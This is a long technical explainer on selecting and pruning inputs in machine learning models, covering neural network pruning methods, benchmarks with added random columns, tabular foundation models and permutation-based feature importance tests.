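Knockoffs need this kind of averaging even when the data and settings stay the same, because the copies are random. *Network knockoffs* (2026) notes that separate draws of the copies can lead to conflicting selections. In a simulation in *Semi-knockoffs* (2026), where a relevant feature was strongly correlated with an irrelevant one, averaging over just five random permutations made the method the most powerful of those compared. Ramdas's version of knockoffs also adds small random amounts to the scores and repeats the selection many times. In the example with 14 features, the first six keep a score of 1. The seventh, which ordinary knockoffs select, gets about 0.90, and the eighth, which they reject, gets about 0.10.

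## How can inputs be pruned from a neural network?

The lasso drops an input from a linear model by setting one coefficient to zero. In a neural network, every input has many coefficients, called weights. Each hidden unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The next layer does the same with the outputs of the first, and so on up to the final answer. An input has no influence if all its weights are zero, but ordinary training almost never makes a weight exactly zero, so pruning needs another way to identify inputs the network doesn't need.

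### Why weight size is a poor guide

The weights of a trained network don't show which inputs matter, although many people assume they do. Rivera (2017), for example, writes in a short wiki entry that the weight on an input represents its importance. Two small examples show why this is wrong.

Ranking inputs by the size of their weights can mislead, because a weight depends on the input's unit of measurement. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 2 on a patient's height in metres. If someone converts the column to millimetres, a weight of 0.002 produces the same total, so the network's answers don't change, but height falls from near the top of the ranking to near the bottom. As with the lasso, rescaling all columns to the same spread solves this problem.

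It doesn't solve the next one. Most hidden units apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a number by 10 before ReLU has the same effect as multiplying by 10 afterwards. One can therefore make all the weights and constants in one layer ten times as large, divide the next layer's weights by ten, and get the same output, so any fixed cutoff on the first layer's weights is arbitrary. Doing this to a single hidden unit can even reverse the ranking of two inputs:

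ReLU(3a) + ReLU(b) = ReLU(3a) + 0.1 · ReLU(10b)

Input a has the larger first-layer weight in the left network and input b has the larger one in the right network, but the two networks compute the same function.

Large weights can also cancel. In the network ReLU(a) + ReLU(5b) − ReLU(5b), b has the largest weights but no effect on the output. Partial cancellation happens easily when two inputs carry the same information. If a unit multiplies a patient's body mass in kilograms by 10 and the same mass in pounds by −4.5, then an extra kilogram raises the total by only 0.08.

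*A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows formally that data can determine which inputs have nonzero first-layer weights, even when they can't determine the weights themselves. If later layers are free to compensate, the first-layer weights can be rescaled, but a zero weight stays zero. The result requires a condition that rules out exact cancellation.

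### Pruning by curvature

In *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), Le Cun, Denker and Solla estimate, for each weight in a trained network, how much the error would rise if that weight were deleted. They wanted smaller networks that generalize better from limited data, and they report that one can often delete half the weights or more without making the network worse.

Let E be the error on the training data. If each weight wᵢ changes by δwᵢ, the error changes by

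δE = Σᵢ gᵢ δwᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢ δwᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼ δwᵢ δwⱼ + higher-order terms,

where gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and hᵢⱼ describes how the effects of two weights interact. The method makes three approximations. It assumes that training has reached a minimum, so that all the slopes are zero. It ignores the interactions, because there is one for every pair of weights. It also ignores the higher-order terms, although these are small only for small changes, and deleting a large weight is not a small change. Deleting weight i means changing it by −wᵢ, so what remains is its *saliency*:

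sᵢ = ½ hᵢᵢ wᵢ²

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 400 has a saliency of 2, while a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.5 has a saliency of 1. Ranking by size would delete the first weight, and ranking by saliency would delete the second.

Unlike weight size, saliency doesn't change under either kind of rescaling. Converting metres to millimetres divides the weight by 1,000 and multiplies the curvature by 1,000², which leaves saliency unchanged. Scaling a ReLU unit up and the next layer down also leaves it unchanged. However, saliency depends on where a column's zero lies. A temperature in kelvins is 273 higher than in degrees Celsius, so deleting its weight removes a much larger contribution from the total. Subtracting each column's average beforehand avoids this.

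Cibas, Soulié and colleagues (1996), in *Variable selection with neural networks*, adapted the idea to whole inputs in a method called Optimal Cell Damage. An input's saliency is the sum of the saliencies of all the weights leading out of it:

Sₖ = ½ Σⱼ hⱼⱼ wⱼ², where j runs over the outgoing weights of input k.

Inputs can be pruned by recursive feature elimination, which repeatedly removes the inputs with the lowest saliency and stops when the error on held-out data starts to rise. The same score can rank hidden units for pruning.

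Ignoring interactions between weights matters more when their saliencies are added up. Suppose an input reaches the output by two paths, with weights of 5 and −5 and a curvature of 1 for each. Each weight has a saliency of 12.5, because deleting it alone would leave nothing to cancel the other. The input's total saliency is 25, but deleting both weights changes nothing, because the interaction term that the method ignores is −25.

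Redundant inputs cause a different error. Two identical columns can both have a clearly positive saliency, even though the network could do without either one after retraining. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dealt with both problems by using all the interactions between weights and calculating how the remaining weights should adjust to each deletion. They found that Optimal Brain Damage and methods based on weight size "often remove the wrong weights". However, their correction requires a very large table of interactions. A first layer with 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units has 100,000 weights, so its table has 10 billion entries.

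All of these scores are based on the training error, so an input that the network uses to memorize its training cases, such as a social security number, gets a high saliency.

### Stochastic gates

Optimal Cell Damage starts from a network whose weights are already spread over every input. The alternative is to select inputs during training, as the lasso does, most obviously by adding a lasso penalty on the first-layer weights. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) points out that plain gradient descent with such a penalty doesn't produce exact zeros, so someone has to choose a cutoff afterwards. In a ReLU network, training can also reduce the penalty without dropping any input, by shrinking the first-layer weights and enlarging those in the next layer.

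Stochastic gates penalize the number of inputs in use instead of the size of their weights. The network multiplies each input x_d by a gate

z_d = max(0, min(1, μ_d + ε_d)),

where μ_d is a trainable number and ε_d is fresh random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A gate of 0 shuts the input out and a gate of 1 passes it unchanged. Training looks for the network weights θ and the gate settings μ that minimize

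average of L(f_θ(x ⊙ z), y) + λ Σ_d Φ(μ_d/σ).

L is the prediction error, x ⊙ z is the list of inputs after gating, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(μ_d/σ) is the probability that gate d is at least partly open, so the sum is the expected number of open gates. Every gate starts at μ = 0.5, so with σ = 0.5 it is initially open 84% of the time.

In each training step, the program draws new noise for every gate, multiplies the inputs by the gates and computes the prediction error. It then adjusts the network weights to reduce this error, and adjusts each μ_d to reduce the error plus the penalty. The penalty always pushes μ_d down. If the input is useful, closing its gate increases the error, which pushes μ_d back up. If the input is irrelevant, nothing opposes the penalty, so the gate gradually closes. After training, the noise is no longer needed, and the network keeps the inputs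 with μ_d above zero. When the signal is weak, the paper recommends using a higher cutoff, such as 0.5, and stopping training early.

The noise keeps the network from avoiding the penalty by combining nearly closed gates with large weights, because weights that are ten times as large would also amplify the noise tenfold. The noise also allows closed gates to reopen. A gate fixed at zero would block all information about whether its input is useful, so it could never reopen, but noise still opens a gate at μ = −0.2 about a third of the time. In one of the paper's runs, the gate of a relevant input closed early in training and reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data.

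*GRAFT* (2026), a model that predicts survival times, still uses random gates. It applies the same gates to all the patients in a training batch, so it selects inputs for the whole population rather than for individual patients. *SAND* (2025) instead selects inputs by adding noise to them, without changing the error function.

### LassoNet

Lemhadri, Ruan and colleagues (2019), in *LassoNet*, brought the lasso penalty itself into neural networks. The network's output is the sum of a linear part and a nonlinear part, θᵀx + g(x). The linear part, called a skip connection, takes each input directly to the output with a single weight θⱼ. Training minimizes

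L(θ, W) + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|, subject to |Wⱼₖ| ≤ M |θⱼ| for every input j and hidden unit k,

where L is now the average prediction error and Wⱼₖ is the weight from input j to unit k of the first hidden layer. If the penalty reduces θⱼ to zero, all of the input's other weights must be zero too, which removes it from the whole network. The number M sets how much nonlinearity each unit of skip weight allows. With M = 0 only the linear part remains, and the method is simply the lasso. As M grows without limit, it becomes an ordinary network.

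Each training step has two parts. The first is an ordinary gradient step on all the weights, which ignores both the penalty and the constraint. The second takes each input's skip weight v and first-layer weights u, and replaces them with the values b and w that minimize

½(v − b)² + ½ Σₖ (uₖ − wₖ)² + t|b|, subject to |wₖ| ≤ M|b|,

where t is λ times the size of the gradient step. Suppose there is one hidden unit, M is 1 and t is 0.5. An input with a skip weight of 0.1 and a hidden weight of 0.3 gets zero for both and drops out. An input with a skip weight of 0.3 and a hidden weight of 2 gets 0.9 for both. The lasso's soft-thresholding rule would have dropped this second input, since 0.3 is less than 0.5, but here the strong hidden weight pulls the skip weight up. This is how LassoNet can keep the inputs of an XOR problem, whose linear effect is zero.

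Training begins with all the inputs and a small λ, then raises λ by a fixed percentage at a time until no inputs are left. This produces a series of networks with fewer and fewer inputs, and one can pick the network that does best on held-out data. Lemhadri and colleagues also tried going from few inputs to many, as is usual for the lasso, but training got stuck in solutions that generalized poorly. The rescaling loophole still exists in principle because LassoNet doesn't penalize the later layers, so the same λ can have different effects in different networks.

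Later work has modified both the training and the penalty. *Adversarial LassoNet* also trains on inputs with small worst-case changes (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating* (2025) multiplies all the weights leading out of an input by one or more trainable numbers. On six real datasets, its versions with three and four factors per weight did better than LassoNet at almost every number of inputs, but the version with two often did worse.

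### Do these methods find the right inputs?

High accuracy with few inputs doesn't show that a method chose the right ones, since redundant inputs can replace each other. To test whether it did, researchers need data with known irrelevant inputs, usually ones they added themselves.

*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026), the largest current benchmark, added columns of random numbers to 71 real datasets. None of the 15 methods it tested selects inputs inside a neural network, so it doesn't settle the question for neural networks. Filters that score each column separately selected the fewest random columns. An algorithm that looks for the Markov blanket did worse than picking columns at random, possibly because it discards redundant columns. The test counts every original column as a correct choice and requires a fixed number of columns, so discarding a redundant one can only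 lower the score.

Du and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025. They generated data in which five inputs determine the outcome and another 195 to 4,995 are irrelevant, using five nonlinear formulas and between 100 and 5,000 cases. They compared the lasso, LassoNet, another neural method called Deep Feature Selection (DFS), and a new method of their own. The lasso did worst throughout. With 2,000 cases, LassoNet found the right inputs almost perfectly on the simplest formula, which is built from squares, even with 1,000 inputs. On the other four, it got substantially worse as the number of inputs grew. It also did much worse on a formula that multiplies inputs together. When there were more inputs than cases, both LassoNet and DFS quickly got worse.

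Their own method selects inputs without training a network. For independent inputs with a standard normal distribution, it averages y · xⱼ · xₖ over the data for every pair of inputs, and y · (xⱼ² − 1) for every single input. An irrelevant input's averages all approach zero as the data grow, so the method keeps the inputs that stand out in the resulting table. It generally needed less data than the neural methods and ran more than ten times as fast as LassoNet. The comparison favors it somewhat, because most of the tests used normally distributed inputs and the neural methods ran with their default settings. The method can also miss relevant inputs. All the averages approach zero if the outcome simply rises linearly with an input. With thousands of inputs, the method first screens them by the single-input averages alone, which would discard both inputs of an XOR problem.

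For XOR, the most informative comparison is an older one, from December 2024. *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues) tests methods on four problems, using 1,000 generated cases with inputs between 0 and 1. In the XOR problem, a case is positive if exactly one of two inputs is above 0.5. In the ring problem, it is positive if the two inputs, plotted as a point, fall on a ring. The third problem has two inputs of each kind, and a case is positive if it meets either condition. The fourth adds two more inputs and a condition on their sum. The researchers added irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 2,048 inputs, and used each method to rank them all. The table shows the percentage of relevant inputs ranked in the top two when two were relevant, the top four when four were, and so on, averaged over all the sizes. The last row shows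 the expected score for a random ranking.

| Method | XOR | Ring | Ring + XOR | Ring + XOR + sum |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| LassoNet | 82 | 35 | 45 | 64 |
| CancelOut (noiseless gates) | 61 | 34 | 38 | 56 |
| Relief | 73 | 40 | 37 | 44 |
| Random forest | 55 | 100 | 89 | 85 |
| Mutual information | 18 | 93 | 40 | 41 |
| Random ranking | 18 | 18 | 20 | 25 |

LassoNet was the best of the 21 methods on XOR, finding both relevant inputs at all nine sizes up to 512. Its average is exactly nine elevenths, so it must have found neither input at 1,024 or 2,048. Neither XOR input separates the labels by itself, so mutual information did no better than chance, and random forests, which combine many decision trees, also had trouble.

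On the other three problems, the random forest did far better than every neural method. In the ring problem, each input alone gives some information about the label, which a tree can use immediately. A neural network trained on 1,000 cases with many inputs can instead fit the noise. With just 64 irrelevant inputs and no relevant ones, a plain network learned the labels of all 1,000 training cases. LassoNet avoided this, probably because it uses held-out data to choose the strength of its penalty. Twelve hours of automatic tuning did not solve the problem for the plain network when there were many irrelevant inputs.

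The evidence on stochastic gates comes mainly from the 2018 paper that introduced them, because Passemiers and colleagues did not test them. In that paper's XOR test, the label depended on only two of many coin flips, and there were about 400 training cases. Over 20 repetitions, the gates typically ranked the two relevant inputs first and second, as did the tree-based methods. On an artificial classification problem with five relevant inputs, 495 irrelevant ones and 450 training cases, the gates' selections matched the relevant inputs better than those of any competing method. In a similar but smaller test of LassoNet, Lemhadri and colleagues added 13 columns of random numbers to the 13 real columns of a table of Boston house prices. The most accurate network used 13 inputs, of which 12 were real.

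The theory covers much less than the experiments. *Support Recovery with Stochastic Gates* (2021) analyzes how well gates recover the right inputs as the data grow, but only for linear models. The original gates paper justifies its method for nonlinear models by assuming that every input in the right set is strongly relevant. This assumption excludes exact copies, and the paper acknowledges that it isn't clear which copy a method should select.

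On real data, the methods can select almost entirely different inputs. Du and colleagues applied three methods (their own, LassoNet and DFS) to 377 genetic variants from 755 people in a study of Alzheimer's disease, to find which variants were associated with scores on a test of cognitive ability. Each method selected 24 variants, but no two methods shared more than three. All three did select variants in NRAP, a gene mainly known for its link to a heart muscle disease.

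## Does dropping irrelevant inputs help a classifier learn?

Whether dropping irrelevant inputs helps depends on the learner. Plain neural networks and support vector machines (which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes) can lose much of their accuracy when a table has many irrelevant columns, so dropping those columns helps. Random forests and the lasso lose very little. The latest models pretrained on large numbers of tables also perform well despite irrelevant columns, although dropping them can still help when a table has very many columns. These findings apply to new cases from the same source as the training data. Dropping a column can make a classifier worse on groups of cases that the training data didn't cover.

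### Chance patterns

Irrelevant columns never hurt the Bayes classifier, but they can mislead a classifier trained on data, because some will match the labels by chance when there are few training examples. With ten patients, a column of coin flips has a 2/2¹⁰, or 1 in 512, chance of separating the sick from the healthy perfectly, either directly or in reverse. Among 1,000 such columns, about two will do so. With 20 patients, the chance that even one of the 1,000 columns will do so is only about 1 in 500.

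Decision trees have this problem even with large tables. Each split divides the cases among branches, so the learner chooses each later split from fewer cases. This is probably why C4.5's error on the Monk1 problem more than halved when C4.5 received only the relevant features. Kohavi and John also mention real data on credit approval and diabetes, where extra features, relevant or not, made C4.5 less accurate.

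Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence and multiplies the results together. An irrelevant feature multiplies the odds by a number close to 1, so accuracy falls very slowly as irrelevant features accumulate. Correlated features can do much more damage, because the learner counts the same evidence several times.

### How many more examples does a learner need?

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calculated how the number of training examples must grow with the number of irrelevant features. The paper compares two versions of logistic regression, a linear model that gives the probability of a positive label as

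p(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σⱼ θⱼxⱼ)).

One version penalizes Σ|θⱼ| (the L1, or lasso, penalty), and the other penalizes Σθⱼ² (the L2, or ridge, penalty).

Suppose there are n features, but a model with only r nonzero coefficients, none larger than K in size, predicts well. Ng's L1 procedure fits a model under each of several limits on Σ|θⱼ| (0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to a maximum C of at least rK) and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its log loss comes within ε of the smaller model's, provided that the number of examples is on the order of

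log n × (a polynomial in r, K, C, 1/ε and log(1/δ)).

Log loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The requirement grows with the logarithm of n, the number of features, so going from 1,000 features to a million only doubles it.

A rough calculation shows where the logarithm comes from. With n random columns and m cases, the largest chance correlation between a column and the label is about √(2 ln n / m). For 1,000 columns and 100 cases, this is 0.37. With a million columns it rises to 0.53, and doubling the cases to 200 brings it back to 0.37.

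The L2 version needs far more examples in the worst case because it is *rotation-invariant*. Each case can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per column. A learner is rotation-invariant if rotating all the points, both training cases and new ones, never changes its predictions. For example, rotating two columns a and b by 45 degrees replaces them with (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. The new table contains the same information, but a label that depended on a alone now depends on both columns.

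Suppose the coefficients on a and b are 3 and 0. After the rotation, the same predictions require coefficients of 2.12 and −2.12. The sum of squares is 9 in both cases, so an L2 penalty does not favor a rule that uses a single column. The sum of absolute values rises from 3 to 4.24, so an L1 penalty does favor such a rule.

Ng proved that every rotation-invariant learner has trouble with some problem in which the label depends only on whether one input, x₁, is above a threshold. With n inputs, the learner needs on the order of n/ε examples to reach an error rate of ε reliably, while a good feature-selection algorithm would need only about log n.

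The proof starts from the known result that, for any learner, some problem with a flat boundary in n dimensions requires n/ε examples. If that problem is rotated until the boundary is perpendicular to the first axis, only x₁ matters. But a rotation-invariant learner makes the same predictions as before, so it needs just as many examples.

According to Ng, the rotation-invariant learners include support vector machines with the usual kernels, the perceptron, logistic regression without a penalty, and neural networks trained by backpropagation from normally distributed starting weights. Naive Bayes and ordinary decision trees are not rotation-invariant because they handle each column separately. The theorem covers only the worst case, so a neural network may need far fewer examples on a particular table.

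The difference also appeared in Ng's simulations on ordinary random data. With 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 version still had a low error rate with 1,000 features, while the L2 version's error rate quickly approached 50%, no better than guessing. L1 also did better with three relevant features, and when every feature carried some information but each coefficient was half the size of the one before.

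### Tests with added columns

In *Effect of Irrelevant Features*, Kuhn and Johnson compared a wider range of learners. They generated a numerical outcome from 20 relevant features using a complicated nonlinear formula, then added between 10 and 200 columns of random numbers. The training sets had 500 or 1,000 cases.

Neural networks with one hidden layer and support vector machines gave the most accurate predictions without the extra columns, but were among the least accurate with them. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, got moderately worse. Ordinary linear regression also got worse, but less so with 1,000 cases than with 500. Random forests and linear regression with a lasso penalty stayed about as accurate as before, though neither had been especially accurate.

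A model's accuracy can hold steady even when the model uses irrelevant columns. The random forests used many of them, because a forest considers only a random subset of the columns at each split, and sometimes that subset contains nothing useful. Averaging over many trees cancels much of the resulting noise. Selection could therefore make the forest's list of inputs much shorter, but it wouldn't make the predictions more accurate.

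The main test for neural networks on real tables is older. In *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning*, Cherepanova, Levin and colleagues (2023) added random columns to 12 datasets and used various methods to select which columns to keep. They then trained a plain network and an FT-Transformer, which uses attention, a mechanism for setting how much weight each input gets. The table shows accuracy in percent on the eight classification datasets when half of all columns were random, with and without selection by a random forest.

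| Dataset | Plain, all columns | Plain, selected | FT-Transformer, all columns | FT-Transformer, selected |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| ALOI | 94.1 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| Covertype | 96.1 | 96.9 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Eye Movements | 53.8 | 58.9 | 67.3 | 71.8 |
| Gesture | 46.6 | 59.4 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Helena | 36.6 | 38.6 | 38.4 | 39.5 |
| Higgs | 79.8 | 81.4 | 81.7 | 82.1 |
| Jannis | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
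| Otto | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.3 | 82.0 |

Selection improved both networks on all eight datasets, but the plain network gained more. The FT-Transformer gained about one point or less on six of them. The test makes selection somewhat easier than it is in practice, because each method kept exactly as many columns as the original table had.

Selection was much less reliable when the added columns were products of original ones, because such products can be informative. Several methods then did worse overall than using every column. In the most extreme case, where three quarters of the columns were added ones, selection by boosted trees cut the plain network's accuracy on ALOI from 95.2% to 45.9%.

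### Models pretrained on many tables

A *tabular foundation model* is a neural network pretrained on a very large number of tables, often artificial ones. It takes a labeled table and some new cases, and predicts the new labels without further training. Because the pretraining tables can include irrelevant columns, the network can learn in advance to recognize such columns.

TabPFN, the best-known model of this kind, performs well even with many random columns. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested it on artificial tables with 1,500 rows and two informative columns, increasing the total number of columns from 4 to 512. It ranked positive cases above negative ones well throughout, though the task was fairly easy because only two columns were informative.

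Some tabular foundation models are less robust. In *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) took 42 real tables with numerical outcomes and added up to seven shuffled copies of each original column. With the most added columns, R², the share of the outcome's variation that the predictions explain, fell by a median of 0.0713 for TabDPT and 0.0014 for TabPFN v2. The newer TabPFN-3 and TabICL v2 also stayed close to their original performance.

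TabDPT turns each row into a single list of numbers before comparing rows, while TabPFN v2 keeps a separate representation for every cell. To test whether this explains the gap, Zhao and colleagues trained small models of both designs on identical artificial problems, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of uncorrelated columns plus noise. Let cⱼ be the average of the outcome times column j. When every column matters, the best estimate of each weight is

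λcⱼ,

with the same shrinkage factor λ for all columns. When only some columns matter, it is

λ qⱼ cⱼ,

where qⱼ is the probability, given the whole labeled table, that column j is one of them.

The first formula is rotation-invariant because it treats all directions alike. The second requires the model to assess each column separately. In line with this, the two designs did about equally well when every column mattered. When only one column mattered, the design with separate cells came much closer to the best possible predictions, and its advantage was larger with 20 columns than with 10.

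A model doesn't have to keep the cells separate throughout. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report from the model's developer, Prior Labs, describes a model that also reduces each row to a single list of numbers, but only after processing every column separately.

Feature selection seems to help these models little on ordinary tables. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, tried four ways of reducing the inputs on 13 small tables without added noise. Three methods dropped columns, and one combined columns into fewer new ones. The median effect on classification was zero for both TabPFN-3 and TabICL v2. When the outcome was numerical, none of the four methods improved either model on any table. On a table of airfoil noise with only five inputs, dropping some of them nearly doubled TabPFN-3's error.

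The results are different for tables with many columns. By default, TabPFN-3 averages eight predictions, and if a table has too many columns to use at once, it bases each prediction on a subset of them. In *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*, Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) instead based all eight predictions on the same columns, the 200 (for classification) or 500 (for numerical outcomes) that boosted trees ranked as most important. This reduced error by 30–67% on genomics, mass-spectrometry and text data, but slightly increased it on three of four datasets of molecules or images.

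The baseline used the default column subsets, so part of the gain may come from including the informative columns every time rather than from removing irrelevant ones. TabPFN-3 already does a similar selection itself for tables with more than 100,000 rows, using a small tree model. When Ning and colleagues reduced the number of training rows, selection became more useful on three of four wide datasets, as expected if the difficulty is in identifying which columns matter.

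A short list of inputs can lose too much information even when there are few labeled examples. *Feature Selection for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) used TabPFN-2.6 to predict properties of molecules from 16 to 128 labeled examples. The model ranked the molecules better with 527 or 2,048 input columns than with a selected set of 16, by about 3 to 4 points on a 100-point scale. Chen, Ding and Akoglu (2026) report consistent gains from selection in *VIP-COP*, but their method selects training rows as well as columns, so the gains aren't evidence that dropping columns alone helps.

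Tables with many features are also becoming less of an obstacle. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that earlier foundation models performed worse on them than carefully tuned conventional models. The new version handles up to 6,000 features and does particularly well on such tables.

### When irrelevant inputs do no harm

Irrelevant columns can sometimes help. If there are very many of them and each varies only slightly, they can have the same effect as a ridge penalty.

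Take a linear model with more columns than cases, so that many sets of coefficients fit the training data exactly, and suppose the learner picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Let X be the table of original columns, y the outcomes, and Z a table of p irrelevant columns with independent random entries of mean zero and variance λ/p. The coefficients on the original columns are then

b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + ZZᵀ)⁻¹y.

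Each diagonal entry of ZZᵀ is a sum of p squares that average λ/p, so it is close to λ when p is large. The other entries are sums of products that nearly cancel. ZZᵀ is therefore close to λ times the identity matrix I, which gives

b ≈ Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

This is exactly the ridge solution with penalty λ. The learner fits chance patterns in the training data by spreading them over thousands of tiny coefficients, whose contributions largely cancel in a new case.

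This works only if the irrelevant columns are weak. Suppose there are 100 cases, the outcome is exactly proportional to one relevant column with a standard deviation of 1, and there are 10,000 irrelevant columns, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then λ is 25, and the relevant coefficient shrinks to about 80% of its correct value. The irrelevant columns add a random error only about 2.5% as large as the relevant column's contribution. A classifier that uses only the sign of the total would hardly be affected.

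If the irrelevant columns instead have a standard deviation of 1, λ is 10,000. The relevant coefficient shrinks to about 1% of its correct value, and the random error is about ten times as large as the relevant column's contribution. This is close to Ng's simulations, where all the columns had the same spread.

Weak irrelevant columns help most when there are about as many original columns as cases, because a model without a penalty then fits a lot of noise. Dropping the weak columns would make such a model worse unless an explicit ridge penalty replaced them. Rescaling every column to the same spread, a routine step before using the lasso, would make the weak columns strong and harmful.

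## How can one tell which inputs a trained model depends on?

A removal test deletes, scrambles or replaces an input to a trained model and measures how much the output or accuracy changes. Different removal tests can give opposite results for the same model, and these results can all be correct because the tests measure different things.

### Four tests of the same model

Suppose a table has two columns, A and B. Each entry in A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and B and the label always equal A. One model trained on this table outputs A and ignores B, so it is always right.

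The simplest test replaces A with a fixed value in every case. If that value is 0, the model answers 0 every time and gets half the cases wrong. This shows how the model would perform if a broken sensor always reported 0. The choice of value matters because replacing A with 0 changes nothing in a case where A is already 0, even though the model's answer depends entirely on A.

Shuffling, which Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, gives each case the value of A from another, randomly chosen case. Everything else stays in place, and the same model runs again. If L is the loss (for example, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), the score of input j is

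average of L(y, f(x with xⱼ taken from another case)) − average of L(y, f(x)).

About half the cases now have the wrong value of A, so the error rate rises from 0 to 50%. Shuffling B has no effect. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two averages instead of subtracting them and call the result *model reliance*. A value of 2 means scrambling the input doubles the loss, and 1 means it makes no difference. They also average over all pairs of cases. A single random shuffle is noisy, so *xplainfi* (2026), a software package for these tests, recommends repeating the shuffle.

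The third test, conditional sampling, replaces A with a random value that is plausible given the other inputs. Here B determines A, so every new value equals the old one and the score is zero. The test measures how much the model relies on information that only A provides. Fisher and colleagues give the example of predicting promotions from age and wealth, which are correlated. Conditional sampling would show how much a model relies on information in wealth that age does not provide.

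The conditional test requires an estimate of which values are plausible. One method in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) predicts the input from all the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the cases and adds them back to the predictions. *xplainfi* lets the user choose which other inputs to take into account. Choosing none gives ordinary shuffling, and choosing all of them gives the full conditional test.

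The fourth test deletes column A, trains a new model on the remaining columns and compares its accuracy with the original model's. The new model learns to use B and makes no mistakes, so the score is again zero. Fisher and colleagues call this *algorithm reliance*, because it shows whether the learning algorithm needs the column. Since the test compares two models, it doesn't measure how much either of them relies on A.

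| Test | Rise in error for A | Rise in error for B | Question |
|--|--|--|--|
| Fixed value of 0 | 50 points | 0 | Would this model do worse if the column always contained 0? |
| Shuffling | 50 points | 0 | Does this model need the right values in this column? |
| Conditional sampling | 0 | 0 | Does this model need information that only this column contains? |
| Retraining | 0 | 0 | Would a new model do worse without this column? |

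A hospital should use the shuffling score to predict what would happen if the device that records A broke tomorrow. If it can train a new model first, it should use the retraining score to decide whether to save money by no longer recording A. If the hospital stopped recording A because of the retraining score but kept the old model, half of the model's answers would be wrong.

As with any redundant inputs, the zeros don't justify removing both columns. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) describes a version of the retraining test that leaves out a group of inputs together. This would detect the problem, but someone has to choose the group.

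For a linear model, the scores have simple formulas, which Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derived for squared error. Let β be the input's coefficient, V its variance, and R the part of that variance that the other inputs can't predict. The scores per case are approximately

- shuffling: 2β²V
- conditional sampling: 2β²R
- retraining: β²R

If the coefficient and the variance are both 1 and the input has a correlation of 0.9 with one other input, the scores are 2, 0.38 and 0.19. The last two shrink toward zero as the correlation approaches 1, while the shuffling score stays at 2.

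Scientists often use these tests to learn about the data rather than one particular model, in which case the model's own errors distort the score. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) finds that, for the retraining test, combining several models into a more accurate one before computing the score works better than averaging their separate scores. For conditional sampling, the main error is the same either way.

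### Inputs that never occur

Shuffling can create impossible cases. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In the example with two copies, shuffling produces cases where A is 1 and B is 0. The whole 50-point effect comes from such mismatches, which never occurred in the training data.

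Training therefore doesn't determine what a model outputs in these cases. Another model might output 1 only if A and B are both 1. It gives the same outputs as the first model on all real data, but shuffling either column raises its error rate by 25 percentage points.

Hooker and Mentch showed how this can distort a ranking of inputs. They trained random forests, neural networks and linear models on 2,000 cases in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had the same weight. When all ten inputs were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When two of the five had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked those two above the other three for forests and networks, and often above an input with a 20% larger weight. The ranking for linear models stayed correct.

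A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant once x₁ is known, but the two inputs are strongly correlated. Plotted against each other, the training cases lie along a diagonal, with empty corners where one input is high and the other low. Shuffling moves many cases into these corners. There, some trees in the forest base their predictions on training cases with a similar x₁ and others on cases with a similar x₂, so the forest's output changes with x₂ even though the true outcome doesn't. Neural networks' predictions in the corners instead vary widely from one training run to the next, which makes both inputs look more important.

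The forest does respond to x₂ in the corners, so shuffling describes the forest correctly. It is misleading only as a measure of how much x₂ matters for the outcome, or for the forest's predictions on the cases it will normally receive. Someone who tampers with the inputs can supply cases that the forest would not normally receive.

Hooker and Mentch found a similar disagreement in real data on hourly bicycle rentals. For a random forest with 14 inputs, shuffling ranked temperature as important. When they shuffled the temperature column and then trained a new forest, temperature looked quite unimportant. The first ranking could still be right about the first forest, because the new one could have learned to get much of the same information from other columns.

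In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) argue for giving up ordinary shuffling. They propose three replacements, including a conditional test and one based on knockoffs, and show that these reduce or eliminate the model's need to extrapolate. But if columns A and B match in every realistic input, a test limited to those inputs can't distinguish a model that reads only A from one that reads only B, because both give identical outputs.

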